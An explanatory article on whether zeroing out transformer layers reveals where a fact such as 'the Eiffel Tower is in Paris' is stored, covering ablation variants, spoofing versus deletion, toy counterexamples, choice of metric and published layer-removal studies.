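# Does zeroing out a transformer layer show where a fact is stored?

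## What zeroing out a layer does to a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model gives "Paris" a high probability, so the link between the tower and the city must be somewhere in the numbers that make up the network. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, want to know where. Localisation is the claim that a fact or ability depends on a particular part of the model. One of the simplest ways to look for evidence of it is ablation, which means running the model with the output of one part replaced, often by zeros, and seeing what changes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a brain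 region gives clues about what that region does.

In the most basic version, researchers remove one layer at a time, record how far the probability of "Paris" falls, and put the layer back. They then conclude that the layer whose removal causes the largest fall stores the fact. Whether that conclusion is justified depends a good deal on what "remove" and "store" mean, and people use both words in several ways.

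### How a transformer turns text into a probability

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

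A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, so that a head working at "in" can copy something over from "Tower". Its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers call it a feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the whole update in one line:

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

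Here z(l) is the state of the residual stream after layer l, and a(l) and m(l) are that layer's attention and MLP outputs. Each layer adds these two outputs to the previous state, so the final state is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers added. What an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds a vector that cancels it.

Transformers differ in what the MLP block takes as input, which matters for ablation. In the equations of McGrath and colleagues, the attention and MLP blocks both take z(l−1). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), the MLP block takes z(l−1) + a(l), the state after attention has added its output. Zeroing the attention output in a model of the second kind therefore also changes what the MLP block in the same layer computes.

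To make a prediction, the model divides the final state at the last token by a measure of the state's size (normalisation), then multiplies the result by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Removing one output from the sum that forms the final state changes the state's size, so the division also rescales every other contribution.

The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over the vocabulary. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 4 for "the" and 3 for "Rome", softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 0.67. If removing a layer lowers the "Paris" logit by 2, the probability drops to 0.21. It also drops to 0.21 if the "Paris" logit stays at 5 and the logit for "the" rises to 6.3.

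Researchers often report the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability), which in this example falls from −0.41 to −1.55. On that scale, a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 is the same size as a drop from 0.02 to 0.01, because both halve the probability. McGrath and colleagues instead use the logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

### Four operations with one name

"Zeroing a layer" can refer to any of the following, and they leave the stream in quite different states.

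| Operation | State after layer l | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the layer | z(l−1) | Everything that earlier layers added |
| Zeroing one output | z(l−1) + m(l), or z(l−1) + a(l) | Earlier work, plus the other half of the layer |
| Zeroing the weights | z(l−1) + a constant, if the layer has bias terms | Earlier work, plus that constant |
| Zeroing the stream | 0 | Nothing, at the positions affected |

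Zero ablation of a whole layer replaces the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks with zeros. This is equivalent to skipping the layer, because it adds nothing to the residual stream, which passes through unchanged. Zeroing only one block's output ablates that block alone. Other kinds of ablation replace the output with something other than zeros, such as an average output.

Zeroing a layer's weights is equivalent to skipping the layer in a model without bias terms, but many models have them. A bias is a fixed vector that a block adds whatever its input, and it remains when the weight matrices are set to zero. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the MLP formula with two biases, one inside the block and one at its output. With that formula, zeroing only the first weight matrix leaves a block that still adds the same vector to the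 residual stream for every prompt. Similarly, zeroing the weights that determine where an attention head attends makes all its attention scores equal, so the head averages over the available positions instead of outputting nothing.

Zeroing the stream is far more drastic than the rest, because it erases the token vectors and the work of all earlier layers along with the layer in question. It is also easy to do by accident. Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a coding guide for a library that gives access to a model's internals, uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The comment "Zero out layer 8" is next to a line that overwrites the entire output of that block of GPT-2, and in GPT-2 the output of a block is the residual stream. The model then has no information about the words in the prompt, so it would give "Paris" the same probability after any other prompt of the same length.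 Running that line for each layer in turn would make every layer look indispensable.

Each operation can also apply at one token position or at all of them. *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024), a tutorial for another such library, zeroes the MLP output of GPT-2's first layer at "Spain" in "The capital of Spain is" and leaves the other four positions alone. If the user names no position, the library intervenes on all of them. Zeroing weights at a single position is harder because every position uses the same matrices, so the code has to swap in the zeroed copy for that position only.

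For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the two obvious places to intervene are "Tower", where the subject ends, and "in", where the model makes its prediction. The choice of position can change the result, because attention heads in later layers can still copy information from "Tower" after someone zeroes the residual stream at "in" halfway up the model. Zeroing the stream at every position removes that information too.

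### Why MLP blocks became the suspects

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In the running example, these are "the Eiffel Tower", "is located in" and "Paris". The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the experimenter checks whether the model outputs the object.

The idea that MLP blocks hold such triples goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They noted that these blocks contain about two thirds of a transformer's parameters and that their arithmetic resembles a lookup. The block compares its input x with a list of key vectors, and the strength of each match sets the weight on a corresponding value vector:

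output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ + b

where f is a simple non-linear function and b is the bias. From a 16-layer model with 65,536 keys they sampled 160, and asked graduate students to read the 25 training snippets that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as snippets about television shows or snippets ending in the same word. Even so, the lookup was nothing like one entry per answer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a block's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top prediction matched none of the top predictions of its individual values.

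In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT, an early model that fills in blanks. (A neuron here is one key with its value.) They scored each neuron by its influence on the correct answer and kept those that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact, about four per fact. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for neurons chosen only because they were highly active. The method therefore finds neurons that affect the answer, but BERT hardly lost the facts, since it kept about 70% of the original probability on average.

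Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar and found one BERT neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". They argue that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" and that calling these knowledge is a mistake. Whether or not "knowledge" is the right word, a search that finds a few neurons for almost anything gives weak evidence of a dedicated fact store when it finds a few for a fact.

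Theoretical work has since weakened the one-neuron-per-fact reading too. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the MLP block as a Hebbian memory, an old model of association that stores a key k and a value v by adding the matrix v kᵀ to the weights. Each fact adds one such matrix, so all the facts share the same weights. Given the key for the Eiffel Tower, the memory returns the value for Paris plus a little of the value for every other fact with a similar key. Garcia and colleagues call these two parts signal and cross-talk, and the memory works as long as the signal is stronger than the cross-talk.

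They prove that, under a mild technical condition, any MLP block of the usual form can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this kind, after correcting for correlations among its hidden features. The same rewriting works for a block that holds no facts, so it isn't enough to show that trained models store facts there. The stronger argument concerns capacity. Earlier measurements found that language models store facts at close to the best rate that information theory allows. Storage in individual neurons falls short of that rate, but Garcia and colleagues show that shared weights can reach it, using MLP blocks they construct by formula.

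If trained models work this way, zeroing an MLP block removes many facts at once, along with whatever else the block contributes.

### The experiment as a reader would run it

1. Pick a model whose internals are open to inspection and the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". Check that "Paris" is among the top predictions. It need not be near certainty, since "the" is also a natural next word.
2. Run the model untouched and record the probability of "Paris". Call it p₀.
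3. Skip layer 1 at all token positions, run the same prompt again, and record the new probability, p₁.
4. Restore layer 1, skip layer 2, and carry on to the top of the stack. A model with 48 layers needs 49 runs in all.
5. Plot the probability of "Paris" against the number of the removed layer, with a horizontal line at p₀ for reference.

The plot will usually have a lowest point, and the tempting conclusion is that the fact lives there.

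### What "stored here" can mean

That conclusion can stand for at least four different claims about a layer.

**The weights encode the fact.** Garcia and colleagues define an MLP block as storing a set of facts if, for each key, its output has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value. They find that a block can meet this definition in isolation and still be of little use inside a transformer, because attention delivers a noisy version of the key, so the dot product with the correct value has to be larger by a clear margin.

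**The layer is necessary for recall.** If the layer is removed and everything else is left running, the model no longer produces the answer. Necessity comes in degrees, and a natural measure is the drop in the answer's log-probability, ln p₀ − ln pₗ, where p₀ is its probability in the intact model and pₗ is its probability with layer l removed. The plot above shows only this necessity. A layer could be necessary because it carries information from "Tower" to "in", without encoding anything about Paris. It's also possible for a layer to encode the fact but be unnecessary because another layer holds a second copy.

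To test whether a layer is sufficient to bring recall back, researchers start from a run in which the model has lost the answer, restore one component's activity from a normal run, and see whether the answer returns. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run the model on "The capital of Germany is", insert one component's saved activity from "The capital of France is", and check whether "Paris" replaces "Berlin". A positive result shows only that the component is sufficient given the rest of the network, which is still running.

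Meng and colleagues rewrite the weights of a single MLP block so that the model places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. The edit controls the answer, but the block may not have held the original fact, since a strong enough new signal might override an answer that came from elsewhere.

Another requirement is specificity, which means that removing, restoring or editing a layer has to affect the target fact more than it affects suitable comparison inputs. For removal, specificity is measured as the drop in log-probability on the target minus the average drop on the comparison prompts. For edits, Niu and colleagues call this requirement locality, meaning that an edit should leave unrelated facts alone.

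What the result can rule out depends on which prompts are compared. *Activation patching*, a set of teaching slides from Heidelberg University, pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with "The Louvre is in Paris", which has a different subject but the same answer. If skipping a layer makes the model equally worse at predicting "Paris" in both sentences, the layer may help the model name Paris or complete sentences in general, and the experiment has found nothing specific to the Eiffel Tower.

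## Why a drop in probability does not by itself give a location

The layer-by-layer experiment ends with a plot whose lowest point is at some layer l. Getting from there to a location takes an argument, and only its first step is a measurement:

1. Skipping layer l lowers the probability of "Paris" more than skipping any other layer does.
2. The probability falls because the model has lost what layer l computed for this prompt.
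3. What layer l computed for this prompt was the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris.
4. If another layer held the link, skipping that layer would have caused at least as large a fall.
5. Therefore, layer l stores the link.

Steps 2 to 4 are assumptions, and simple counterexamples show that each can be false. Researchers who do lesion studies draw a weaker conclusion. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) says they take a deficit after damage to a region to mean that the region is involved in producing the behaviour. A region can be involved in many ways besides storage. The paper adds that ablation studies try to find out whether a model uses a concept, but do not characterise how.

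### What zeroing takes out and what it puts in

Zeroing a layer's output removes the original vector and gives later layers a vector of zeros instead. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the resulting damage into deletion, where information the component carried about the input is lost, and spoofing, where the replacement value acts as a false signal to later layers.

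Spoofing can happen in two ways. The replacement may make the model process "The Eiffel Tower is in" as if it were a different prompt, such as one about the Colosseum. Or it may conflict with the information about the prompt that remains in the rest of the network. Later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training, so there is no reason to expect them to respond sensibly.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deleting information and replacing it with misleading information, using a classifier with two possible inputs, x and x′, and two labels. The classifier relies entirely on one component and always gives the right label probability 1. If an ablation only removed that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label probability 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead runs the classifier on x with the component's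 value from x′, it gives the wrong label probability 1, and the loss is infinite. In both cases the component no longer carries any information about x, but the losses are very different.

If two replacement values both contain no information about the prompt but one does more damage, the missing information can't explain the difference, so the extra damage must be spoofing. There is no particular reason to expect zero to be the less damaging value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but still describes zero as "an arbitrary value to the model". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, but the output of a transformer layer does not generally default to zero. Li and Janson measured both kinds of damage on one language task and found that spoofing made up most of the damage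 from zeroing a typical component.

Contradictory information is a problem for other kinds of intervention too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions push a model's internal states away from those it has on natural inputs. This is sometimes harmless, because the change lies in directions that don't affect later layers, but it can also activate what the paper calls hidden pathways. A follow-up, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), notes that researchers treat intervention results as evidence about a model's natural mechanism, which assumes that the model could plausibly be in the altered state. Zeroing a layer may well violate that assumption. The probability of "Paris" could then fall because of a pathway that the intact model doesn't use to produce the answer.

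A layer could also look important just because the network is fragile at that point. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers. They replaced a block's output with its average, then compared the damage with that from the same change with its coordinates randomly shuffled. Shuffling kept the size and place of the change, but the change no longer matched what the block had computed. In the MambaVision models, the two did almost the same damage to accuracy. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. So step 2 of the argument can be roughly right for one network and mostly wrong for another, and you can't tell which from the size of the drop.

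### A toy model with layers A, B and C

The following model is invented, and small enough to check by hand. Ten answers compete to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", and nine of them always have a logit of 0. Two layers matter:

- Layer A adds 5 to one coordinate of the residual stream, whatever the prompt.
- Layer B holds the fact. On prompts about the Eiffel Tower it adds 4 to the "Paris" logit, but only if the coordinate that A writes to is above 3. On other prompts it adds nothing.

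In the intact model, the coordinate is 5, so B adds its 4, and "Paris" has probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) = 54.6 / 63.6 = 0.86.

Zeroing B reduces the "Paris" logit to 0, which makes all ten answers equally likely and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10. Zeroing A instead sets the coordinate to 0, so B's condition fails and the "Paris" logit and probability are again 0 and 0.10. Both runs produce identical logits for all ten answers, so no measure computed from the model's output can distinguish them. But A does the same thing on every prompt, so its output carries no information about Paris or anything else in the text.

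Holding A's output at its usual 5, like zeroing it, removes any information A could have carried about the prompt, but the probability of "Paris" stays at 0.86. By Li and Janson's argument, the whole drop from zeroing A is therefore spoofing. Zeroing B is deletion, because B normally outputs zero on prompts about other things, and zeroing it here removes the fact itself.

Suppose the model also has a backup layer, C, which adds the same 4 to the "Paris" logit on prompts about the Eiffel Tower whenever B adds nothing. Zeroing B then leaves the probability at 0.86, because C supplies the missing 4. Zeroing C alone also leaves it at 0.86, because B still adds its 4. A sweep that zeroes one layer at a time would therefore show no drop for either layer, although both hold the fact.

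The problem gets worse if C has the same condition as B and also requires A's coordinate to be above 3. The table gives the probability of "Paris" under each intervention.

| Intervention | A and B only | With backup C | With C also dependent on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Zero A | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Hold A at 5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Zero B | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Zero C | – | 0.86 | 0.86 |
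| Zero B and C | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last column, zeroing one layer at a time points clearly to layer A alone as the fact's location, but A is the only one of the three layers that doesn't hold the fact.

### Storage without a drop

Philosophers of causation described the kind of effect seen in layer C long before transformers existed. Ablation relies on a counterfactual test, in which a part counts as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Mueller goes through the standard cases in which this test misses real causes. In one, called overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If only one rock is removed, the bottle still breaks, so by the test neither rock broke it. In another, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers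 had not. Layer C is a case of preemption, as are the backup attention heads that researchers have found in real models.

Overdetermination can also hide a fact. Suppose layers B and C each add 4 to the "Paris" logit on every Eiffel Tower prompt, giving a logit of 8 and a probability of 0.997. Zeroing either layer lowers the logit to 4 and the probability to 0.86, a fall of 14 percentage points. Zeroing B in the model without C lowered the probability by 76 points, although B adds the same amount to the logit in both models. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in large language models. When several components favour the same answer, their effects usually add up, so zeroing any one of them has some effect.

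Because the layers' contributions add up, a different difficulty arises if the fact is spread thinly across them. Say ten layers each add 0.4 to the "Paris" logit. Zeroing any one of them lowers the probability from 0.86 to 0.80. In a real model the ten drops would differ slightly, and anyone using this procedure would identify the layer with the largest drop as the store. A plot of 48 layers always has a lowest point, whether or not the fact is in one place. Millière and Buckner point out that the effects of local damage become much harder to interpret when a network spreads its representations out like this.

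Both kinds of error also occur when researchers ablate something much narrower than a layer. A common experiment trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, then removes the direction the probe uses and checks whether the model does worse. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after the removal and found that it matched the original probe's accuracy in every case tested. Because the information was still present in other directions, Jiang points out, neither a large drop nor a near-zero one can show whether the model needed it. A more thorough removal reversed the conclusion and showed that representations that had looked irrelevant accounted for most of the model's performance on the task.

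### Layers that matter without holding the fact

A better replacement value helps with spoofing, as holding A at 5 did, but it does not solve the whole problem, because a component can carry information that the answer really depends on without containing the fact.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". If an experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on random words, the neuron no longer receives "Nobel" and the model no longer predicts "Prize". This is deletion in Li and Janson's sense, because the replacement removes information about the prompt. But the head only moved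 a word from one position to another, and the association with "Prize" is in the neuron.

Zeroing out a layer could lower the probability of the correct answer about the Eiffel Tower even if the layer doesn't store the fact. The layer might instead combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" into one subject, or recognise that the prompt asks for a location. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations also encode that the sentence is in English and states a fact about a location, and an ablation that disturbs any of this information can lower the probability too.

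A layer can also matter to the answer because it cancels the effect of another layer. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. He survives because he ducks, and he ducks because of the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved his life, since he would have been fine without it. In the toy model, suppose that an early layer adds 6 to the "Rome" logit on any prompt about a famous monument, and a later layer subtracts the 6 when the monument is not in Rome. Zeroing only the later layer leaves "Rome" with a logit of 6 against 4 for "Paris", and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.12. Zeroing both layers brings it back to 0.86. The later layer looks almost as important as B, but it adds nothing to the "Paris" logit.

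### How the choice of measure picks the winner

Even the measurement in step 1 depends on what "falls most" means. The softmax makes each token's probability depend on the logits of all tokens, so an ablation can lower the probability of "Paris" without changing anything specific to Paris.

Suppose an ablation halves every logit in the toy model. This could happen if the ablation doubles the size of the final state by adding something in a direction that affects no logit, because the final normalisation then makes everything else half as large. "Paris" now has a logit of 2 and the other nine answers still have 0, so its probability is e² / (e² + 9) = 7.4 / 16.4 = 0.45. It has lost nearly half its probability but is still the top answer by a wide margin.

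Other changes affect the measures differently. Let "Rome" and "the" be two of the nine other answers, and compare three ablations.

| Effect of the ablation | Probability of "Paris" | Log-probability | "Paris" logit minus "Rome" logit | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.86 | −0.15 | 4 | 1 |
| Halves all logits | 0.45 | −0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| Raises "the" to 5 | 0.26 | −1.35 | 4 | 2 |
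| Raises "Rome" to 3 | 0.66 | −0.42 | 1 | 1 |

If these were the effects of removing three different layers, the layer whose removal raises "the" would show the largest drop in both probability and log-probability. The logit difference would put the layers in the opposite order from probability. The layer whose removal raises "Rome" would come first, and the one whose removal raises "the" would come last, with a score of zero. Rank would change only for the layer whose removal raises "the".

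Log-probability measures how well the model predicts the next word, so it reflects damage from any source. The logit difference measures how strongly the model favours Paris over one particular rival, so it isn't affected by removing a layer that only helps the model predict that a city name comes next. Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend it for this reason in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Their example is an attention head that raises the logits of all names equally, which would seem relevant to choosing between two names if its effect were measured by probability. Rank does not change when all logits shrink together, so Kousar and Zia use it to separate a loss of evidence from a loss of confidence. But rank changes only when the answer moves above or below another word, so it misses any other change in the logits.

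The choice of measure can change which location appears most important. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject of factual prompts with random noise in GPT-2 XL, then restored MLP outputs to see which ones brought the answer back. Measured by probability, the effects at the subject's last token were 1.74 times those at its middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for one experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference increases only modestly.

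The same change in a logit also moves probability more in the middle of its range than near the ends. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even less sensitive because it counts only whether the top answer is right. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on an arithmetic task where it scored 0%, so no ablation could lower its score. On a simple copying task it scored 99.5%, but an ablation could considerably reduce its confidence without changing any answers. Log-probability could still show changes on both tasks.

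Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they suggest computing several, since this takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. The logit difference can also mislead in damaged models. If the wrong answer is ahead, any damage that makes the probabilities of all answers more equal will narrow the gap and look like an improvement, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

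### What a drop is good evidence for

Zeroing is still useful. Removing A in the toy model does change the answer, and a full explanation of how that model produces "Paris" has to mention the coordinate A writes to. But it is a mistake to say that A stores the fact. It is safer to conclude from a drop in probability that the component matters to the model's output on that input, at least when it is replaced with zero.

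The evidence is stronger if the drop in probability is repeatable and selective. A drop that recurs across different wordings of the fact is unlikely to be an accident of one prompt. If the drop is much larger for the Eiffel Tower than for suitable comparison inputs, that is evidence that the layer is not like A, whose removal would disable every fact that relies on the same coordinate.

Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn on the copying task, using half the prompts to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them. The heads ranked almost the same in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974. On the test prompts, zeroing one of the chosen heads lowered log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. The effects were real and repeatable, but Huang could not reliably show that the five heads mattered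 more for copying than for arithmetic, when compared with random heads.

Huang ranks causal claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The evidence for the five heads reaches the third level, intervention effect. Claiming that a layer stores a fact requires evidence at a higher level, because the claim concerns what the layer contributes and how.

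Zeroing also takes very little compute. All of Huang's experiments on GPT-2 small took about 200 seconds on a laptop-class processor. This makes zeroing a reasonable way to choose candidates for slower tests. Heimersheim and Nanda call this exploratory work, as opposed to confirming a hypothesis. In the toy model without C, the sweep narrows the search to A and B, and one further run with A held at 5 eliminates A. With C present, the same sweep could miss B altogether. The compensation that researchers have measured in real models is usually partial, though, so some of the drop in probability tends to remain visible.

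## Experiments that remove one layer at a time

Most researchers who have removed layers one at a time from real models wanted to know which layers matter, or which ones they could cut to save computing time, rather than where a particular fact is stored. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) skipped each layer in turn in Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, and measured perplexity on a large collection of text. Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other layer barely raised perplexity.

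Belrose and colleagues take this as a sign that a transformer refines its prediction step by step. For every layer, the vector it adds points slightly in the direction that lowers the loss at least 95% of the time. The alignment is weak (the cosine similarity never exceeds 0.05 in absolute value), so each layer makes a small correction and the model can work without any one of them.

These perplexity results don't establish where a fact is stored, because perplexity averages over every token in the text and very few tokens depend on any one fact. Pythia could lose all its information about the Eiffel Tower without a visible change in the average.

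Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B on a word-prediction test. Skipping an early layer made performance collapse, but skipping any one of the middle layers did little harm. However, replacing a run of middle layers with repeats of the centre layer did more harm than skipping the run. A layer can therefore do something that its neighbours don't, even if removing it does little harm.

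### Cornerstone layers

In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) separately removed attention and MLP blocks from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has several MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The six test sets covered reading comprehension, science questions, physical common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to.

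Zhang and colleagues first estimated a Shapley value for each block. This measure from game theory is used here for the average change in accuracy when a block is added back to a model that is missing various other blocks. To keep the computation manageable, they removed at most four neighbouring blocks at a time. In each model three blocks stood out, together accounting for between 29.1% and 37.5% of the total value, and they call these "cornerstone layers". They then removed each block on its own. Blocks are numbered from 0.

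| Model | Cornerstone blocks | Average drop without one of them | Average drop without another block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 3 | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 0, experts 0, experts 1 | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Removing one cornerstone block usually reduced the Llama models to chance accuracy, while Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tasks. The agreement between the Shapley values and the single removals is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from removing blocks and scoring the same tasks. But the gap is too large to dismiss easily, and the same few blocks ranked highest for tasks that have little in common.

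Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the cornerstone blocks turn the token vectors into a form that every later layer depends on, and that the remaining blocks overlap in what they do. Their experiments don't test either hypothesis directly.

### Why a cornerstone layer would look like the home of every fact

Suppose someone removes one block at a time from Llama 3 8B and measures the probability of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". Without its first MLP block, the model performs close to chance, so the probability of "Paris" drops sharply. So do the probabilities of "Tokyo" after "The capital of Japan is" and of the right answer to a question about a pronoun. Anyone who takes the largest drop as the storage location would therefore conclude that the first MLP block stores both facts and the answer to the pronoun question.

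Ranking layers by how much their removal lowers the probability of the correct answer is unlikely to single out the layer that stores the fact. Probability can't fall below zero, so removing a layer that breaks the model already causes nearly the largest drop possible. Removing a middle layer that held the only copy of the Eiffel Tower fact could do little more than match that drop.

Subtracting the damage to unrelated prompts from the damage to the target prompt changes how the layers rank. In an invented example, removing an early layer lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.001, both on the Eiffel Tower prompt and on prompts about unrelated facts. Log-probability drops by 6.7 in both cases, so none of the damage is specific to the Eiffel Tower prompt. Removing a middle layer lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.40 and doesn't affect the unrelated prompts,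 so the whole drop of 0.69 in log-probability is specific.

A specific damage of zero doesn't rule out the early layer as the place where the fact is stored, either. Its MLP block could hold the fact and also do work that every prompt needs. If removing the layer makes the whole model collapse, the collapse hides the loss of the fact. Leaving the first layer out of the sweep isn't a safe fix, since one of the cornerstone blocks in Llama 3 70B is in its fourth layer.

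Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced the weights of each layer in a 135-million-parameter model with the average of its neighbours' weights. Replacing layer 11, which he calls the "model brain", raised perplexity on ten test sentences by 63,419%. This is weak evidence for that label, because it comes from ten sentences and one small model, and because the increase would look the same whether the layer did the model's reasoning or only kept its internal values in a workable range.

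### A disputed inference about retrieval

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed the layers of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and tested key-value retrieval, in which the model must find the value paired with a given key. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. Accuracy stayed near perfect when they removed any later layer. They conclude that retrieval ability "is encoded primarily in early representations".

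Their design supports the claim that Llama 3.1 8B needs its early layers for this task but can do it without any one of the later layers. Several later layers could still contribute together, or some could compensate when another is removed.

To show that the early layers encode retrieval in particular, Song and colleagues would need a control task with the same format but no retrieval, such as repeating the last word of the prompt. If removing the early layers also ruined performance on that task, we could learn very little about retrieval from the drop of 0.8. Their other experiments suggest this might happen, since removing early layers of the same model lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, by up to 0.3 or 0.5, depending on how they scored it.

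On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, removing an early layer lowers the score by only 0.06 to 0.08. This smaller drop doesn't establish selectivity, because the raw drops on the two tasks aren't comparable. A model with near-perfect retrieval can lose almost its entire score, while a model that starts at 0.4 on a five-option test can lose only 0.2 before it is guessing. A fairer comparison would divide each drop by the difference between the model's normal score and chance.

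Key-value tests usually list the pairs in the prompt, so the model has to copy the answer from there. Recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris requires retrieving the answer from the weights, and the two abilities could well depend on different layers.

Song and colleagues ran the same test on the older Llama 1 7B. Removing one of the first two layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.6, and removing layer 8 or layer 10 also lowered it slightly. They then removed single attention heads from layers 8 and 10 and found several in layer 8 whose removal lowered accuracy by up to 0.05 each. These small drops are arguably better evidence about retrieval than the large one. Related models tolerate the loss of most middle layers, so when removing one hurts retrieval, the damage is less likely to be general. A sweep on a non-retrieval task in Llama 1 could test this.

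### A sweep over factual questions

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) addressed the question of where facts are stored more directly in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They zeroed all the weights and biases in one layer at a time, which amounts to skipping it, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and three further-trained versions of each. They tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and two sets of maths problems.

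On the maths problems, a few layers far from the start of the model had unusually large effects. Removing layer 23 in the Qwen models, or layer 15 or 18 in the Llama models, cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23, so the drop was not part of a general collapse. On TriviaQA no layer stood out, and the largest drops were between 10% and 30%. That range presumably excludes the very earliest layers, because the models stopped producing coherent text without them.

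Nepal and colleagues conclude that factual recall has no critical layers. This is true of recall on average, but it doesn't show that each fact is spread across layers. If each fact were stored in exactly one of 32 layers, and the facts were divided equally among them, removing any one layer would eliminate about 3% of the correct answers. The accuracy plot would be flat even though every fact had a precise location. To tell whether facts are spread out or stored in single layers, researchers have to measure the drop for each fact as they remove each layer, then compare the drops across facts.

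Answer length could also explain the contrast with maths. A maths solution takes many steps, and an error in any of them can make the final answer wrong, while a trivia answer is often only a word or two. If removing a layer makes each step slightly less reliable, the layer could look critical for maths and unimportant for trivia.

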